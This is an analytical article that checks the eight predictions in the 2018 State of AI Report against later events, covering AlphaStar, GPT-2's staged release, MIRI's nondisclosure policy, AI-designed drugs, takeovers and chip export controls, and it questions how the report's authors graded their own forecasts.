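# The 2018 State of AI Report's eight predictions and how its authors graded them

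## The eight predictions and the verdicts they received

The State of AI Report is a yearly survey of artificial intelligence by Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, who invest in machine-learning companies. They published the first edition on 29 June 2018, as a slide deck of more than 150 pages on research, talent, industry and politics. One slide near the end is headed "8 predictions for the next 12 months". Benaich and Hogarth graded those predictions a year later in their second edition, and the report's website now lists every prediction since 2018 with its verdict. The list shows three hits, one partial and four misses for 2018.

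Benaich, who has a Cambridge doctorate in cancer biology, had just set up the investment firm Air Street Capital. Hogarth had co-founded the concert service Songkick and held stakes in over 30 start-ups. On the last pages of *State of AI*, Benaich and Hogarth (2018) declared that they were investors in or advisers to companies whose work they cited, either personally or through funds. They named ten start-ups and eight public companies but did not give the size of any stake. One of the public companies is Alphabet, which owns DeepMind, the London laboratory whose success is the subject of one prediction. These interests are relevant to the verdicts as well as the predictions, because Benaich and Hogarth graded the predictions themselves.

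### Where the predictions came from

The research predictions follow from the deck's opening chapter. In it, Benaich and Hogarth describe AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and OpenAI Five, a team of five software agents that learned the video game Dota 2 in a similar way. A DeepMind result on another hard video game was an obvious next prediction.

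Four of the other predictions, on takeovers, trade and secrecy, grew out of the politics chapter, which surveys national AI strategies. China had announced in July 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, with an industry worth $150bn. France committed €1.5bn in March 2018 and, separately, made foreign takeovers of AI companies subject to government approval. Britain, the European Commission and South Korea published their own plans in April and May. The chapter then turns to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign takeovers on security grounds. The US government had used it to block two important semiconductor deals within the past year. Benaich and Hogarth trace the tension to China's dependence on foreign chips. China imported $260bn worth a year, its own chip industry was small compared with America's, and Chinese buyers had been acquiring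 chip companies abroad.

Hogarth had set out the reasoning at greater length in *AI Nationalism*, published about two weeks before the deck. The essay argues that machine learning will change both economies and armies, that the resulting instability will force governments to act, and that they will do so by protecting their own companies. It lists nine things a state can do, roughly from the most common to the least, with funding research first, blocking foreign acquisitions sixth and nationalising companies last. Hogarth expected much more activity towards the bottom of the list "over the next few years". The slide predicted the same kind of event within twelve months, which is a much stronger claim.

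### What Benaich and Hogarth predicted

In their original order, the eight predictions run as follows.

1. A laboratory in China "makes a significant research breakthrough". Hogarth's essay cites an estimate that China's share of papers submitted to big AI conferences had risen from 5% to 50% in a decade. It adds that researchers in North America and Europe were still the most influential, and that this gap would probably start to close.

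2. DeepMind has a "breakthrough result" in applying reinforcement learning to StarCraft. Reinforcement learning means training a system by trial and error, with rewards for actions that serve a goal. StarCraft is a strategy game in which players build up an economy and an army in real time, without seeing everything their opponent does.

3. Deep learning "continues to dominate the discussion without major alternatives appearing". Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, the technique behind most of the results in the deck. The sentence joins two claims, that the technique stays dominant and that no serious rival turns up.

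4. The first therapeutic drug discovered using machine learning "produces positive results in trials".

5. Technology companies with headquarters in China or the United States buy machine-learning companies based in Europe, for a total of more than $5bn.

6. The government of a country in the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, blocks the acquisition of a leading machine-learning company. The would-be buyer has to be a technology company with its headquarters in the United States or China, and the authors define "leading" as a valuation above $100m.

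7. In the trade war between America and China, access to semiconductor companies in Taiwan and South Korea becomes "an explicit part" of the dispute. Hogarth's essay makes the same connection: the market leaders in Taiwan and South Korea were far larger than their Chinese rivals, so both places would become more fraught for American and Chinese foreign policy.

8. A major research institution "goes dark", meaning that it refrains from publishing key work in the open, and it does so "due to geopolitical concerns".

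The two takeover predictions conflict slightly. In his essay, Hogarth names five British companies, among them the chip designer Graphcore and the drug-discovery firm Benevolent, and asks what the government would do if Amazon, Google or Tencent made one of them a multi-billion-dollar offer. He answers, "At present, nothing." If he were right, such an offer would go through and count towards the $5bn. If a government blocked the deal, it would instead count towards the prediction about blocked takeovers. Both predictions could still come true within a year, but only if there were enough large offers for some to succeed and at least one to be blocked.

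The essay also compares $5bn with earlier deals. Google had paid £400m for DeepMind in 2014, so it would have taken about eight to ten deals of that size to reach $5bn. A Chinese buyer had taken over the German robot maker Kuka for €4.5bn in 2016, and one more purchase of that size would have come close to that total or passed it. The outcome therefore depended heavily on whether a single very large deal closed inside the window, and on whether a company like Kuka counts as a machine-learning company.

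### The verdicts

The second edition, *State of AI Report 2019* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2019), came out on 28 June 2019, so the predictions had one day less than a full year to come true. Its eighth slide restates the 2018 predictions and gives an outcome for each. Reviewing one's own forecasts was unusual enough to attract notice. A short article on the data-science news site KDnuggets, also titled *State of AI Report 2019* (2019), describes the review as an effort "to promote honesty and accountability".

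That slide shows the outcomes as graphic marks. The table below uses the verdicts from the State of AI Report's online scorecard, which puts them into words. The slide and the scorecard should agree, because the State of AI Report (2026) promises in its published grading rules that it never quietly revises a verdict. The table's middle columns separate what the 2018 wording settles from what it leaves to the grader.

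| Prediction in brief | Settled by the 2018 wording | Left to the grader | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese research breakthrough | The laboratory is in China | What makes a breakthrough significant | Hit |
| StarCraft | DeepMind, reinforcement learning, the game | How well the system must play, and under what rules | Hit |
| Deep learning dominates | No major alternative appears | Whose discussion counts, and what "major" means | Partial |
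| Machine-learning drug | First of its kind, with positive trial results | The stage of the trial, and how much of the discovery the software must do | Miss |
| Takeovers in Europe | US or Chinese technology buyers, European targets, more than $5bn in total | Which targets are machine-learning companies | Miss |
| Blocked takeover | OECD government, US or Chinese technology buyer, target worth over $100m | Whether pressure short of a formal block is enough | Miss |
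| Chips in the trade war | Taiwanese and South Korean companies, an explicit role | Who has to make the role explicit, and whether both countries must feature | Miss |
| Institution "goes dark" | Key work withheld, for geopolitical reasons | Which institutions are major, and which work is key | Hit |

Only two of the eight predictions include a sum of money, and both missed. Each of the three hits depends on at least one adjective, such as "significant" or "major", that Benaich and Hogarth never defined. The hits may still be correct, but readers have to decide what those adjectives mean before checking them.

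A hit is a prediction that came true within the window, and a miss is one that did not. The State of AI Report defines a partial as a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition. For example, the event may have happened on a different scale, someone other than the named actor may have driven the trend, or a figure may have fallen just short of the threshold. The State of AI Report also acknowledges that grading involves judgement, that its authors do it themselves, and that readers should treat partials "with appropriate suspicion".

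The next round of grading contains a clear example of a partial. In 2019, Benaich and Hogarth predicted that Google would have a major quantum-computing breakthrough and that five new start-ups would form around quantum machine learning. A year later, Hogarth and Benaich (2020), in *State of AI Report*, marked this "Sort of", which the online scorecard records as a partial. Google had delivered its breakthrough, but they could name only four companies working explicitly on quantum machine learning. The one partial from 2018, the deep-learning prediction, is harder to fit to the definition because it has no size, named actor or threshold that events could narrowly miss. The failed condition would have to be the absence of major alternatives.

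### What changed in the restatement

Benaich and Hogarth shortened their predictions when they restated them in 2019, and dropped some of the conditions. The most important omission is the phrase "due to geopolitical concerns" from the prediction about an institution going dark. Without it, a laboratory that withholds work for any reason would seem to qualify.

That phrase matters to the verdict. Hogarth's essay also speaks of laboratories going dark, but gives a different motive: they stop sharing some research so as not to help malicious actors such as terrorists or rogue states. Hogarth thought this the most likely outcome, and quoted the charter of the AI company OpenAI, in which the company expects "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing. The essay treats rivalry between states as a consequence, because secrecy could create a Cold War dynamic. Hogarth, who co-wrote the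 deck, had thus described a safety motive two weeks before it appeared, yet the prediction specifies a geopolitical one. An institution that held back its work for fear of misuse would match the essay's forecast and the shortened prediction of 2019. The hit depends on whether it would also match the 2018 prediction, which is doubtful.

The 2019 slide also omits the $100m valuation from the prediction about a blocked takeover, which could make the prediction seem either easier or harder to meet. Without a figure, someone reading only that slide might count the blocked takeover of a very small company. But $100m was a low bar for a "leading" company, given that DeepMind had sold for £400m before its best-known results. The same reader might therefore dismiss a blocked $150m takeover and grade the prediction a miss, even though the deal would have counted under the original wording.

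Hogarth and Benaich seem to have made a habit of shortening their predictions when they reviewed them, perhaps because slides have limited room. One of the 2019 predictions was that a large company outside the five American technology giants would adopt privacy-preserving machine learning "to beef up their data security and user privacy policy". The 2020 review omitted that purpose, just as the previous year's review had omitted the geopolitical motive. Hogarth and Benaich graded the prediction "Yes" because drug companies had formed a consortium for drug discovery.

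None of this technically breaks the grading rules, which bar anyone from editing a prediction's original wording after publication. The 2018 slide is unchanged, but the online scorecard prints its full sentences beside verdicts that Benaich and Hogarth first published next to shorter ones. The website's page on the first edition, Benaich and Hogarth's *State of AI Report 2018* (2018), notes that the forecasts had concrete qualifiers, and that a later event "resembling the topic would not necessarily meet the original prediction". That is the right standard, and it means testing the full 2018 wording for both hits and misses.

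The verdicts on the four failed predictions are also hard to check, because the State of AI Report gives almost no evidence for them. The 2019 slide has no evidence text for any of the four, and the online scorecard later gave the same reason for each: "Did not happen." This falls short of the report's assurance that anyone who finds a verdict too generous will find "the evidence to disagree" on the page. An event that never took place leaves little to cite, but for the European takeovers, the authors could have listed the deals they counted and added them up. They did something similar in 2020 for a prediction that no self-driving company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019, when they gave the mileages of Waymo, Cruise and Baidu, the highest of which was 1.45 million. For the four misses of 2018, readers have to gather the equivalent figures and events from other sources.

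## Checking the predictions marked as hits or partial

The online scorecard gives a short reason for each of the three hits and the partial, but no evidence for the four misses. It appears in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, a web page that also lists the forecasts still open. The reasons for the hits name particular events, so a reader can check whether each event happened between 29 June 2018 and 28 June 2019 and met every condition of the original prediction. Only the StarCraft prediction easily meets both requirements.

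### A research breakthrough in China

Benaich and Hogarth based this hit on two events. A Chinese team trained an image-recognition model in four minutes, and Chinese laboratories won the ActivityNet contest, though the contest took place too early to count.

ActivityNet is a yearly competition for programs that recognise what people are doing in videos, such as walking a dog or vacuuming a floor. In 2018 it had six tasks, two of which had two tracks each, making eight rankings. Teams from China led all eight, as Ghanem, Niebles and colleagues report in *The ActivityNet Large-Scale Activity Recognition Challenge 2018 Summary* (2018). Baidu and Tsinghua University won two each, and Renmin University of China shared another first place with Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won clearly at finding when an action starts and ends in a long video, scoring 38.53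 to the runner-up's 35.49, but Tsinghua only narrowly beat DeepMind, by 21.08 to 21.03, at locating people's actions within film clips.

The contest took place at CVPR, a computer-vision conference that ran from 18 to 23 June 2018. Benaich and Hogarth published their prediction six days after the conference ended, so the Chinese results cannot confirm a forecast about the following twelve months.

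The four-minute model falls inside the window, as researchers at Tencent and Hong Kong Baptist University published it on 30 July 2018. *Highly Scalable Deep Learning Training System with Mixed-Precision* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes training two networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to compare image-recognition systems. AlexNet, the older and simpler network, trained in four minutes and then identified 58.7% of the test photographs correctly. ResNet-50 took 6.6 minutes on 2,048 graphics chips and reached 75.8%. The best earlier system built on graphics chips had needed 15 minutes on 1,024 of them and reached 74.9%.

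Teams speed up this kind of training by dividing the photographs among many chips, so the network learns from a very large batch at each step, in this case about 64,000 photographs. Large batches tend to make the finished network less accurate. An earlier group had seen ResNet-50's accuracy fall from 75.4% to 73.2% at the same batch size. The chips also have to combine their results after every step, and with a thousand or more chips this can take longer than the calculations.

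Jia and colleagues dealt with the first problem partly by adjusting the learning rate separately for each layer of the network. They did most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which are faster to process, and switched to more precise 32-bit numbers for that adjustment. To address the second problem, they combined small messages between chips and passed some of them through groups of chips, which cut the number of steps.

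Whether this is a "significant research breakthrough" is debatable. In its favour, training ResNet-50 on eight chips took 29 hours, and a researcher who gets an answer in minutes instead can try many more ideas. Benaich and Hogarth had argued in the 2018 deck that hardware limits the pace of progress in deep learning. The team also kept its accuracy at a batch size where others had lost accuracy.

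On the other hand, other groups had already cut ResNet-50's training time from an hour to 30 minutes, then 20, then 15. The layer-by-layer learning rates and the mixing of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers came from earlier papers. Much of the gain came from extra hardware. If the 15-minute system had scaled perfectly to twice as many chips, it would have finished in 7.5 minutes, though this comparison is rough because the two systems used different chips and perfect scaling is very hard to achieve. The paper made an existing kind of model faster to train but did not give it any new ability.

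On this evidence, a partial is fairer than a hit. The State of AI Report's definition of a partial includes a predicted event that happened on a different scale, and a speed record fits that description. A more important Chinese result from the same twelve months could still justify the hit, but Benaich and Hogarth did not cite one. The prediction was also easy to get right. If Chinese researchers were writing about half the papers submitted to big AI conferences, as Hogarth's essay suggested, at least one Chinese laboratory was almost certain to produce something a generous grader could call significant.

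### DeepMind and StarCraft

DeepMind announced AlphaStar on 24 January 2019, almost seven months into the window. The program plays StarCraft II, the sequel to StarCraft. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes how it learned in two stages.

In the first stage, AlphaStar learned to imitate human players from anonymized game records released by Blizzard, the game's publisher. After this stage, it won 95% of its games against the built-in "Elite" opponent, which plays at about gold level, a middling rank for a human player.

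The second stage was reinforcement learning. DeepMind set up a league of agents, which began as copies of the imitation-trained program and played against one another. Each agent adjusted its play according to whether it won or lost. DeepMind kept adding new agents and froze older versions as opponents, so that new agents had to beat the latest strategies while still being able to beat the early ones. This matters in StarCraft because, as in rock-paper-scissors, no single strategy beats all the others. DeepMind also gave some agents specific goals, such as defeating one particular rival or building more of a certain unit, which kept the strategies varied. The league ran for 14 days, and each agent played the equivalent of up to 200 years of StarCraft. DeepMind then picked agents for the matches against humans from the mixture that was hardest to exploit.

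AlphaStar first beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional, 5-0. On 19 December 2018, after another week of training, it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the ten strongest players of his in-game race, by the same score. According to DeepMind, no earlier system had come close to professional level, even with simplified rules or maps.

The matches had important limits, even though DeepMind described them as "without any game restrictions":

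- StarCraft II has three races, each with its own units and abilities. AlphaStar could play only one, Protoss, only against other Protoss players and only on one map. TLO normally played a different race, so he was not at his strongest.
- Human players see one part of the map at a time and have to move a camera to see the rest. AlphaStar received information about every visible unit at once, as if it were playing with the view zoomed out.
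- AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute, fewer than either opponent. But DeepMind added a clarification five days after the announcement, acknowledging that in short bursts the program sometimes performed more effective actions than both men.

DeepMind later trained a version that had to move the camera as a person does. In an exhibition match, MaNa beat a prototype of this version that had trained for only seven days. The camera version was almost as strong as the original in DeepMind's internal ratings, and DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than its wider view. One loss by a prototype does not disprove that, but internal ratings are weaker evidence than matches against professionals. In October 2019, DeepMind provided stronger evidence when it reported that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster level, the game's highest league, with all three races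 and a camera-limited view. This result cannot count towards the verdict because it came four months after the window closed.

The StarCraft prediction should stay a hit. Benaich and Hogarth predicted a breakthrough in applying reinforcement learning to the game, and ten wins out of ten against professionals is a breakthrough. They did not say that the program would master every race or see the game as a human does. The best objection is that AlphaStar began by copying people, but reinforcement learning then raised its skill from about 3,000 points to nearly 7,000 by the time it beat MaNa, according to DeepMind's own estimates.

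### Deep learning without a rival

Benaich and Hogarth explain the one partial with "Yes, but not entirely clear how to evaluate this." This is candid, but it does not support the verdict, because a partial needs a condition that failed and they name none. If the answer is yes, the prediction was a hit, and if they could not evaluate it, they had no basis for any verdict.

The prediction's wording makes it hard to check. "The discussion" might mean research papers, press coverage or conversations among investors, and deep learning could dominate one while becoming less prominent in another. "Dominate" has no numerical threshold. A "major" alternative might be a technique that many laboratories adopt, or one that produces a single remarkable result.

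It is also unclear what would count as an alternative. Reinforcement learning is a weak candidate, because AlphaStar, for example, used it to train a deep neural network. A better candidate came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies how to keep very advanced AI safe. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that MIRI was looking for entirely new foundations for optimisation, as an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains deep networks. But MIRI was keeping the technical details private and was not trying to match the speed or efficiency of existing methods. Few people would say that a major alternative had appeared, but the prediction includes no criteria for ruling that out.

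The State of AI Report describes its forecasts as having "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". This one has only the deadline. A version that Benaich and Hogarth could have tested might read:

> More than half of the papers at the NIPS machine-learning conference in December 2018 will report results from a neural network with at least three layers. On 28 June 2019, every program in first place across the latest ActivityNet rankings will use such a network.

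The first sentence tests whether deep learning dominates, and the second tests whether a rival has overtaken it. Two people could each read the same random sample of papers, count those that use neural networks and compare their totals. If only one of the sentences came true, anyone could see why the verdict was a partial. The threshold of one half is arbitrary, and a rival might emerge in a field other than video recognition, but a reader could have shown that the forecasters were wrong if they were.

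It is fairest to leave the original prediction ungraded. If the scorecard must include a grade, "hit" fits the stated reason better than "partial".

### An institution that "goes dark"

For this hit, Benaich and Hogarth cite MIRI's decision to keep most of its research private and OpenAI's decision to withhold the language model GPT-2. Both happened within the prediction period. The hit is harder to justify because the prediction also required the institution to act "due to geopolitical concerns", a condition the 2019 slide left out.

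MIRI announced its policy in the same November 2018 post. Under this policy, which Soares called "nondisclosed-by-default", most results would stay inside MIRI unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. He explained that MIRI was in a hurry to reduce existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future, and that writing for outsiders took time away from research. He also doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-finished ideas.

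Another reason was that safety research might help others build more powerful AI. Soares compared this with probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to developing programs that can. Because it is hard to predict where a basic insight will lead, he favoured long delays before publication. Secrecy also helped the researchers concentrate. Some had been avoiding ideas that might be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew discussion would stay private. He accepted that the policy had substantial drawbacks, including making it harder to recruit, raise money and get feedback.

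None of these reasons concerns rivalry between countries. The post quotes a MIRI board member, Anna Salamon, who describes the institute as mostly leaving political questions to others. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* gave a similar explanation at the time, reporting MIRI's worry that open publication could speed up progress towards a superintelligent machine that nobody can control.

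OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts during training, and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says the company was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications". OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and abusive posts. It also withheld the training data and code, but released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model.

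In May 2019 OpenAI released a larger version, with 345 million parameters, and shared the two largest with selected partners in AI and security. It called this "staged release", meant to give people time to study each model before the next came out. In a follow-up after the window had closed, OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months. OpenAI was therefore delaying publication of the model, and it had never hidden the research behind it.

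OpenAI comes closest to geopolitics when it remarks that some of the malicious actors already at work online are "political in nature". The examples that follow are fake accounts and teams that harass people. Some governments run such operations, but OpenAI does not name one or mention competition between states. It also repeats the line from its charter about "safety and security concerns" reducing what it publishes. "Security" could in principle include national security, but the dangers OpenAI lists are fraud, abuse and disinformation. A closer match came more than seven years too late, in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had consulted the US government on what to disclose about weaknesses in internet cryptography. They decided not to publish their methods, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026).

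The prediction also required a "major" institution, and MIRI may not qualify. Axios called it "prominent", and it had influence among people who worried about advanced AI. But it was small by the standards of the 2018 deck, in which Benaich and Hogarth report that DeepMind spent $138m on staff as it grew to 400 employees. Salamon contrasted MIRI with the "many larger and richer organizations" that had begun to discuss AI safety. The withheld research may not have been "key work" either. MIRI considered it vital, but Soares guessed that most outsiders would find it academically interesting but of no practical use.

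OpenAI has a better claim than MIRI to be a major institution, and GPT-2 has a better claim to be key work, since it set records on several standard language tests. But OpenAI published its paper on the model, so it fits the phrase "goes dark" less well than MIRI does. Together the two cases seem to meet most of the prediction's conditions, but neither meets the one about geopolitics.

The prediction deserves a partial. Benaich and Hogarth foresaw that AI researchers would begin to hold back work because of its possible consequences, which was not obvious in a field where people routinely posted their papers online for free. They were wrong about the motive. A strict reader could reasonably call the prediction a miss, because only the motive separates it from the safety-driven secrecy that OpenAI's charter had already announced. The State of AI Report now lists the prediction under "Safety",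 although it has a separate category for geopolitics.

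## Checking the four predictions marked as misses

The State of AI Report's scorecard marks all four predictions "Did not happen" without qualification. That is accurate for the predictions about the drug and the European takeovers. The prediction about blocked takeovers nearly came true in April 2019, and the one about Asian chipmakers came close enough to deserve partial credit.

### A drug discovered using machine learning

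Researchers use machine learning to pick a drug's target (the molecule in the body that it acts on), to design a compound that fits the target, or to find a new use for an existing compound. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) notes that there is no agreed standard for calling a drug "AI-discovered". Finding a new use for an existing compound is not really discovering a drug, so a fair minimum here is that machine learning did much of the work of choosing the target or designing the compound.

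"Positive results in trials" is just as loose. A phase 1 trial gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people to check its safety and find a dose. Phase 2 tests whether it seems to work in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 tests it on as many as 3,000. About 70% of drugs get through phase 1, so passing it is weak evidence that a drug is any good. Benaich and Hogarth wrote of a "therapeutic drug", which suggests the trial should show some benefit to patients. That normally means phase 2, which only about a third of drugs pass.

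On that reading, the prediction had almost no chance. Phase 2 alone can last two years, so a drug would have needed to be in patients, or nearly so, when the 2018 report came out. The most likely candidates at the time were existing compounds with a new use, such as REC-994, which the Utah company Recursion was developing for a disease of the brain's blood vessels. On 30 January 2020, seven months after the window closed, the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner Sumitomo Dainippon announced that a compound designed with AI was about to enter phase 1. They presented it as the first of its kind, but later dropped it after disappointing phase 1 results.

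Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib best fits the prediction's wording. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal disease that scars the lungs. One of Insilico's programs searched biological data, publications and grant texts for genes that might drive the disease, and ranked an enzyme called TNIK first. Other software then generated compounds to block TNIK. Ren and colleagues reported in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024) that the drug was safe in a phase 1 trial of 78 healthy volunteers. A grader who accepted a safety trial as a "positive result" could call the prediction true from that point, about five years late.

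On 3 June 2025, *Nature Medicine* published evidence of benefit from a phase 2a trial, an early and small version of phase 2. Buntz (2025), in *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*, described it as possibly the first peer-reviewed result at this stage for a drug whose target and molecule both came from generative AI. According to Insilico's own account in Springer Nature Communities, *AI Meets IPF*, doctors at 22 sites in China enrolled 71 patients and randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Neither the doctors nor the patients knew who was getting the drug.

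The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9 ml) and fell by 20.3 ml in the 17 patients on the placebo (95% confidence interval −116.1 to 75.6 ml). Levels of a blood protein linked to scarring also fell, with the largest drop at the 60 mg dose.

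This result is encouraging but not conclusive. The gap between the two groups is about 119 ml, and a rough calculation combining their margins of error puts the uncertainty at about 130 ml either way, so the true difference could be zero. Insilico also highlights the best of three dosing schedules, which makes a lucky result more likely. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the trial as a test of safety and tolerability, and *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* calls the drug a potential milestone only "if its efficacy is confirmed".

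Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has much stronger evidence of benefit but a weaker claim to the label. Nimbus Therapeutics, a Massachusetts start-up, developed it by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation. After declaring success in a phase 2 trial, Nimbus sold the drug to the Japanese company Takeda in December 2022 for $4bn in guaranteed cash, according to BioPharma Dive. In phase 3, more than half the patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, according to AJMC (2025). In a direct comparison, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients, against 14% for Sotyktu, an approved drug that works in the same way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is due to decide whether to approve zasocitinib in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

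Whether zasocitinib counts depends on how large a role machine learning must have played. In Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, a member of the development team says that the drug's "AI design features" led them to expect the strong binding they found. If that contribution is enough, the prediction came true by the end of 2022. If the software must also find the target, the best date is June 2025, and only if a small trial counts as proof.

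AI drug discovery as a whole has moved more slowly than its investors hoped. According to AIAIAI.FYI's tracker, no drug discovered or designed with AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) explains that these drugs have done better than others in phase 1, but that the lead may not last into later trials. It also describes failures, including a Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS that never got beyond an early trial. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reported that a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* called the clinical impact of AI "disappointingly limited". Venture capitalists have put more than $40bn into the field this decade, yet very few of its drugs have got past phase 2. The software has become good at proposing candidates, but it is still as hard as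 before to show that a drug works in large and varied groups of patients.

### European takeovers worth more than $5bn

The total fell far short of the prediction, unless "machine learning company" includes almost any business that runs on software. The table lists large or relevant purchases that American and Chinese technology companies announced or completed during the prediction period.

| Buyer and target | Date | Price | A machine-learning company? |
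|---|---|---|---|
| PayPal, iZettle (Sweden) | Completed September 2018 | $2.2bn | No, card payments |
| DXC Technology, Luxoft (Switzerland) | Completed June 2019 | $2bn | No, software services |
| Ant Financial, WorldFirst (Britain) | Announced February 2019 | About $700m, by press reports | No, currency transfers |
| Apple, Shazam (Britain) | Completed September 2018 | About $400m, by press reports | Arguable, it recognises songs |
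| Alibaba, data Artisans (Germany) | Announced January 2019 | About $100m, by press reports | Arguable, software for live data |
| Facebook, Bloomsbury AI (Britain) | Announced July 2018 | At most $30m, by press reports | Yes |
| Twitter, Fabula AI (Britain) | Announced June 2019 | Not disclosed | Yes |

The seven deals total about $5.4bn, which would just pass the threshold. But $4.9bn of that comes from iZettle, Luxoft and WorldFirst, which are not normally considered machine-learning companies. The other four total a little over $500m, about a tenth of what the prediction required. The list is incomplete because buyers often don't disclose what they paid for a small start-up, but it would take a great many such deals to fill a gap of $4.5bn. Counting deals by announcement date lowers the total further, because PayPal and Apple announced their purchases before the window opened.

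A single big deal could have changed the result. In March 2019, the American chipmaker Nvidia agreed to pay $6.9bn for Mellanox, which makes networking equipment for data centres, but this didn't count because Mellanox was Israeli. Qualcomm, another American chipmaker, had agreed to buy NXP of the Netherlands for $44bn, but gave up on 25 July 2018 after failing to get approval from China. Even if the deal had gone through, it would have counted only on a very generous definition, because NXP made chips for cars and bank cards.

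Later deals have not made the prediction come true either. AMD agreed to buy the Finnish laboratory Silo AI for $665m in July 2024, and Workday agreed to buy Sana, a Swedish maker of AI software for offices, for about $1.1bn in September 2025. Both targets clearly qualify, and the purchases were large by European standards, but even in the same year they would have totalled little more than a third of $5bn.

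### A government blocks a takeover

The United States is an OECD member, so an American block on an acquisition by a Chinese technology company would count if the target was a leading machine-learning company worth more than $100m. The collapse of Qualcomm's deal to buy NXP does not count, whether or not NXP qualifies as such a company, because China is not an OECD member.

On 1 August 2018, Germany's cabinet authorised a veto on the sale of Leifeld Metal Spinning to Yantai Taihai, a Chinese industrial group. The buyer had withdrawn shortly before, so Germany never had to use the veto. Blocking the deal would not have fulfilled the prediction anyway, because Leifeld's work had little to do with machine learning. The company had about 200 employees and made metal-shaping machines useful in the aerospace and nuclear industries.

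Two American cases come closer, and both involve the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States.

Reuters reported on 27 March 2019 that the committee had told Beijing Kunlun Tech, a Chinese games company, that its ownership of the dating app Grindr was a security risk. Kunlun agreed in May to sell the app. It had paid about $245m for Grindr in two stages. The buyer and the price fit the prediction, but a dating app is not a leading machine-learning company.

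PatientsLikeMe, a website where people with serious illnesses share data about their symptoms and treatments, is a better candidate. Its majority owner was iCarbonX, a Shenzhen company that uses AI to analyse health data and had led an investment of more than $100m in PatientsLikeMe in 2017. CNBC reported on 4 April 2019 that the committee was forcing iCarbonX to sell its stake, and the American health insurer UnitedHealth bought PatientsLikeMe that June. The government and iCarbonX, as the buyer, meet the prediction's conditions, and PatientsLikeMe's valuation probably does too.

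The case still doesn't fit the prediction for two reasons. PatientsLikeMe had valuable data for machine learning, but its business was the patient network. The committee also undid an acquisition two years after it happened, rather than blocking one. A grader might overlook the second difference, since the government's aim and the effect on the buyer were much the same. The first matters more, because the prediction was about a machine-learning company. The prediction should remain a miss, though the scorecard would be more useful if it mentioned the case.

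Later deals came close but did not clearly meet every condition. In December 2020, France refused to let the American company Teledyne buy Photonis, which makes components for night-vision equipment. An OECD government had formally blocked an American technology company from buying a target worth several hundred million dollars, but again the target was in the wrong business. Nvidia's attempt to buy the British chip designer Arm, announced in September 2020 at $40bn, ended in February 2022 after the US Federal Trade Commission had sued to stop it. Arm matters a great deal to AI, but it designs general-purpose processors, and the companies abandoned the deal before a court could rule. The 2020 State of AI Report correctly predicted that Nvidia would not complete the purchase.

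### Taiwanese and South Korean chips

This is the most doubtful of the four verdicts. "Access" could mean China's ability to buy chips from companies in Taiwan and South Korea, or to use their factories and know-how. For access to be "an explicit part" of the trade war, the US or Chinese government had to make it an open issue.

The first relevant event came on 29 October 2018, when the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese company trying to make memory chips. Three days later, the Justice Department announced criminal charges against Jinhua and its Taiwanese partner, UMC, for stealing trade secrets from the American chipmaker Micron. UMC, which had been developing the technology Jinhua needed, suspended the work. American pressure had cut a Chinese company off from a Taiwanese one, although the US government presented the matter as theft and a threat to national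 security.

The larger event came in May 2019, when the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, on its Entity List. Companies needed a licence to send Huawei American goods or technology. The rule also covered products made abroad, but generally only if controlled American content made up more than 25% of their value. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactured Huawei's most advanced chips, concluded that its products fell below that limit and said it would keep supplying Huawei. The best argument for a miss is that the United States targeted China's largest technology company without cutting off its access to Taiwanese chips.

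China then directly pressed South Korean companies to keep selling to its side in the trade war. The *New York Times* reported on 8 June 2019 that Chinese officials had summoned foreign technology companies earlier that week and warned them of serious consequences if they went along with the American ban. The companies included Samsung and SK Hynix, the world's two largest makers of memory chips. The warning came three weeks before the prediction window closed.

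Those warnings are very close to what Benaich and Hogarth described. The main objections to counting them are that China delivered them in private and that no comparable demand about Taiwanese companies had become public. "Did not happen" is still too harsh a grade, and the prediction better fits the State of AI Report's own definition of a partial.

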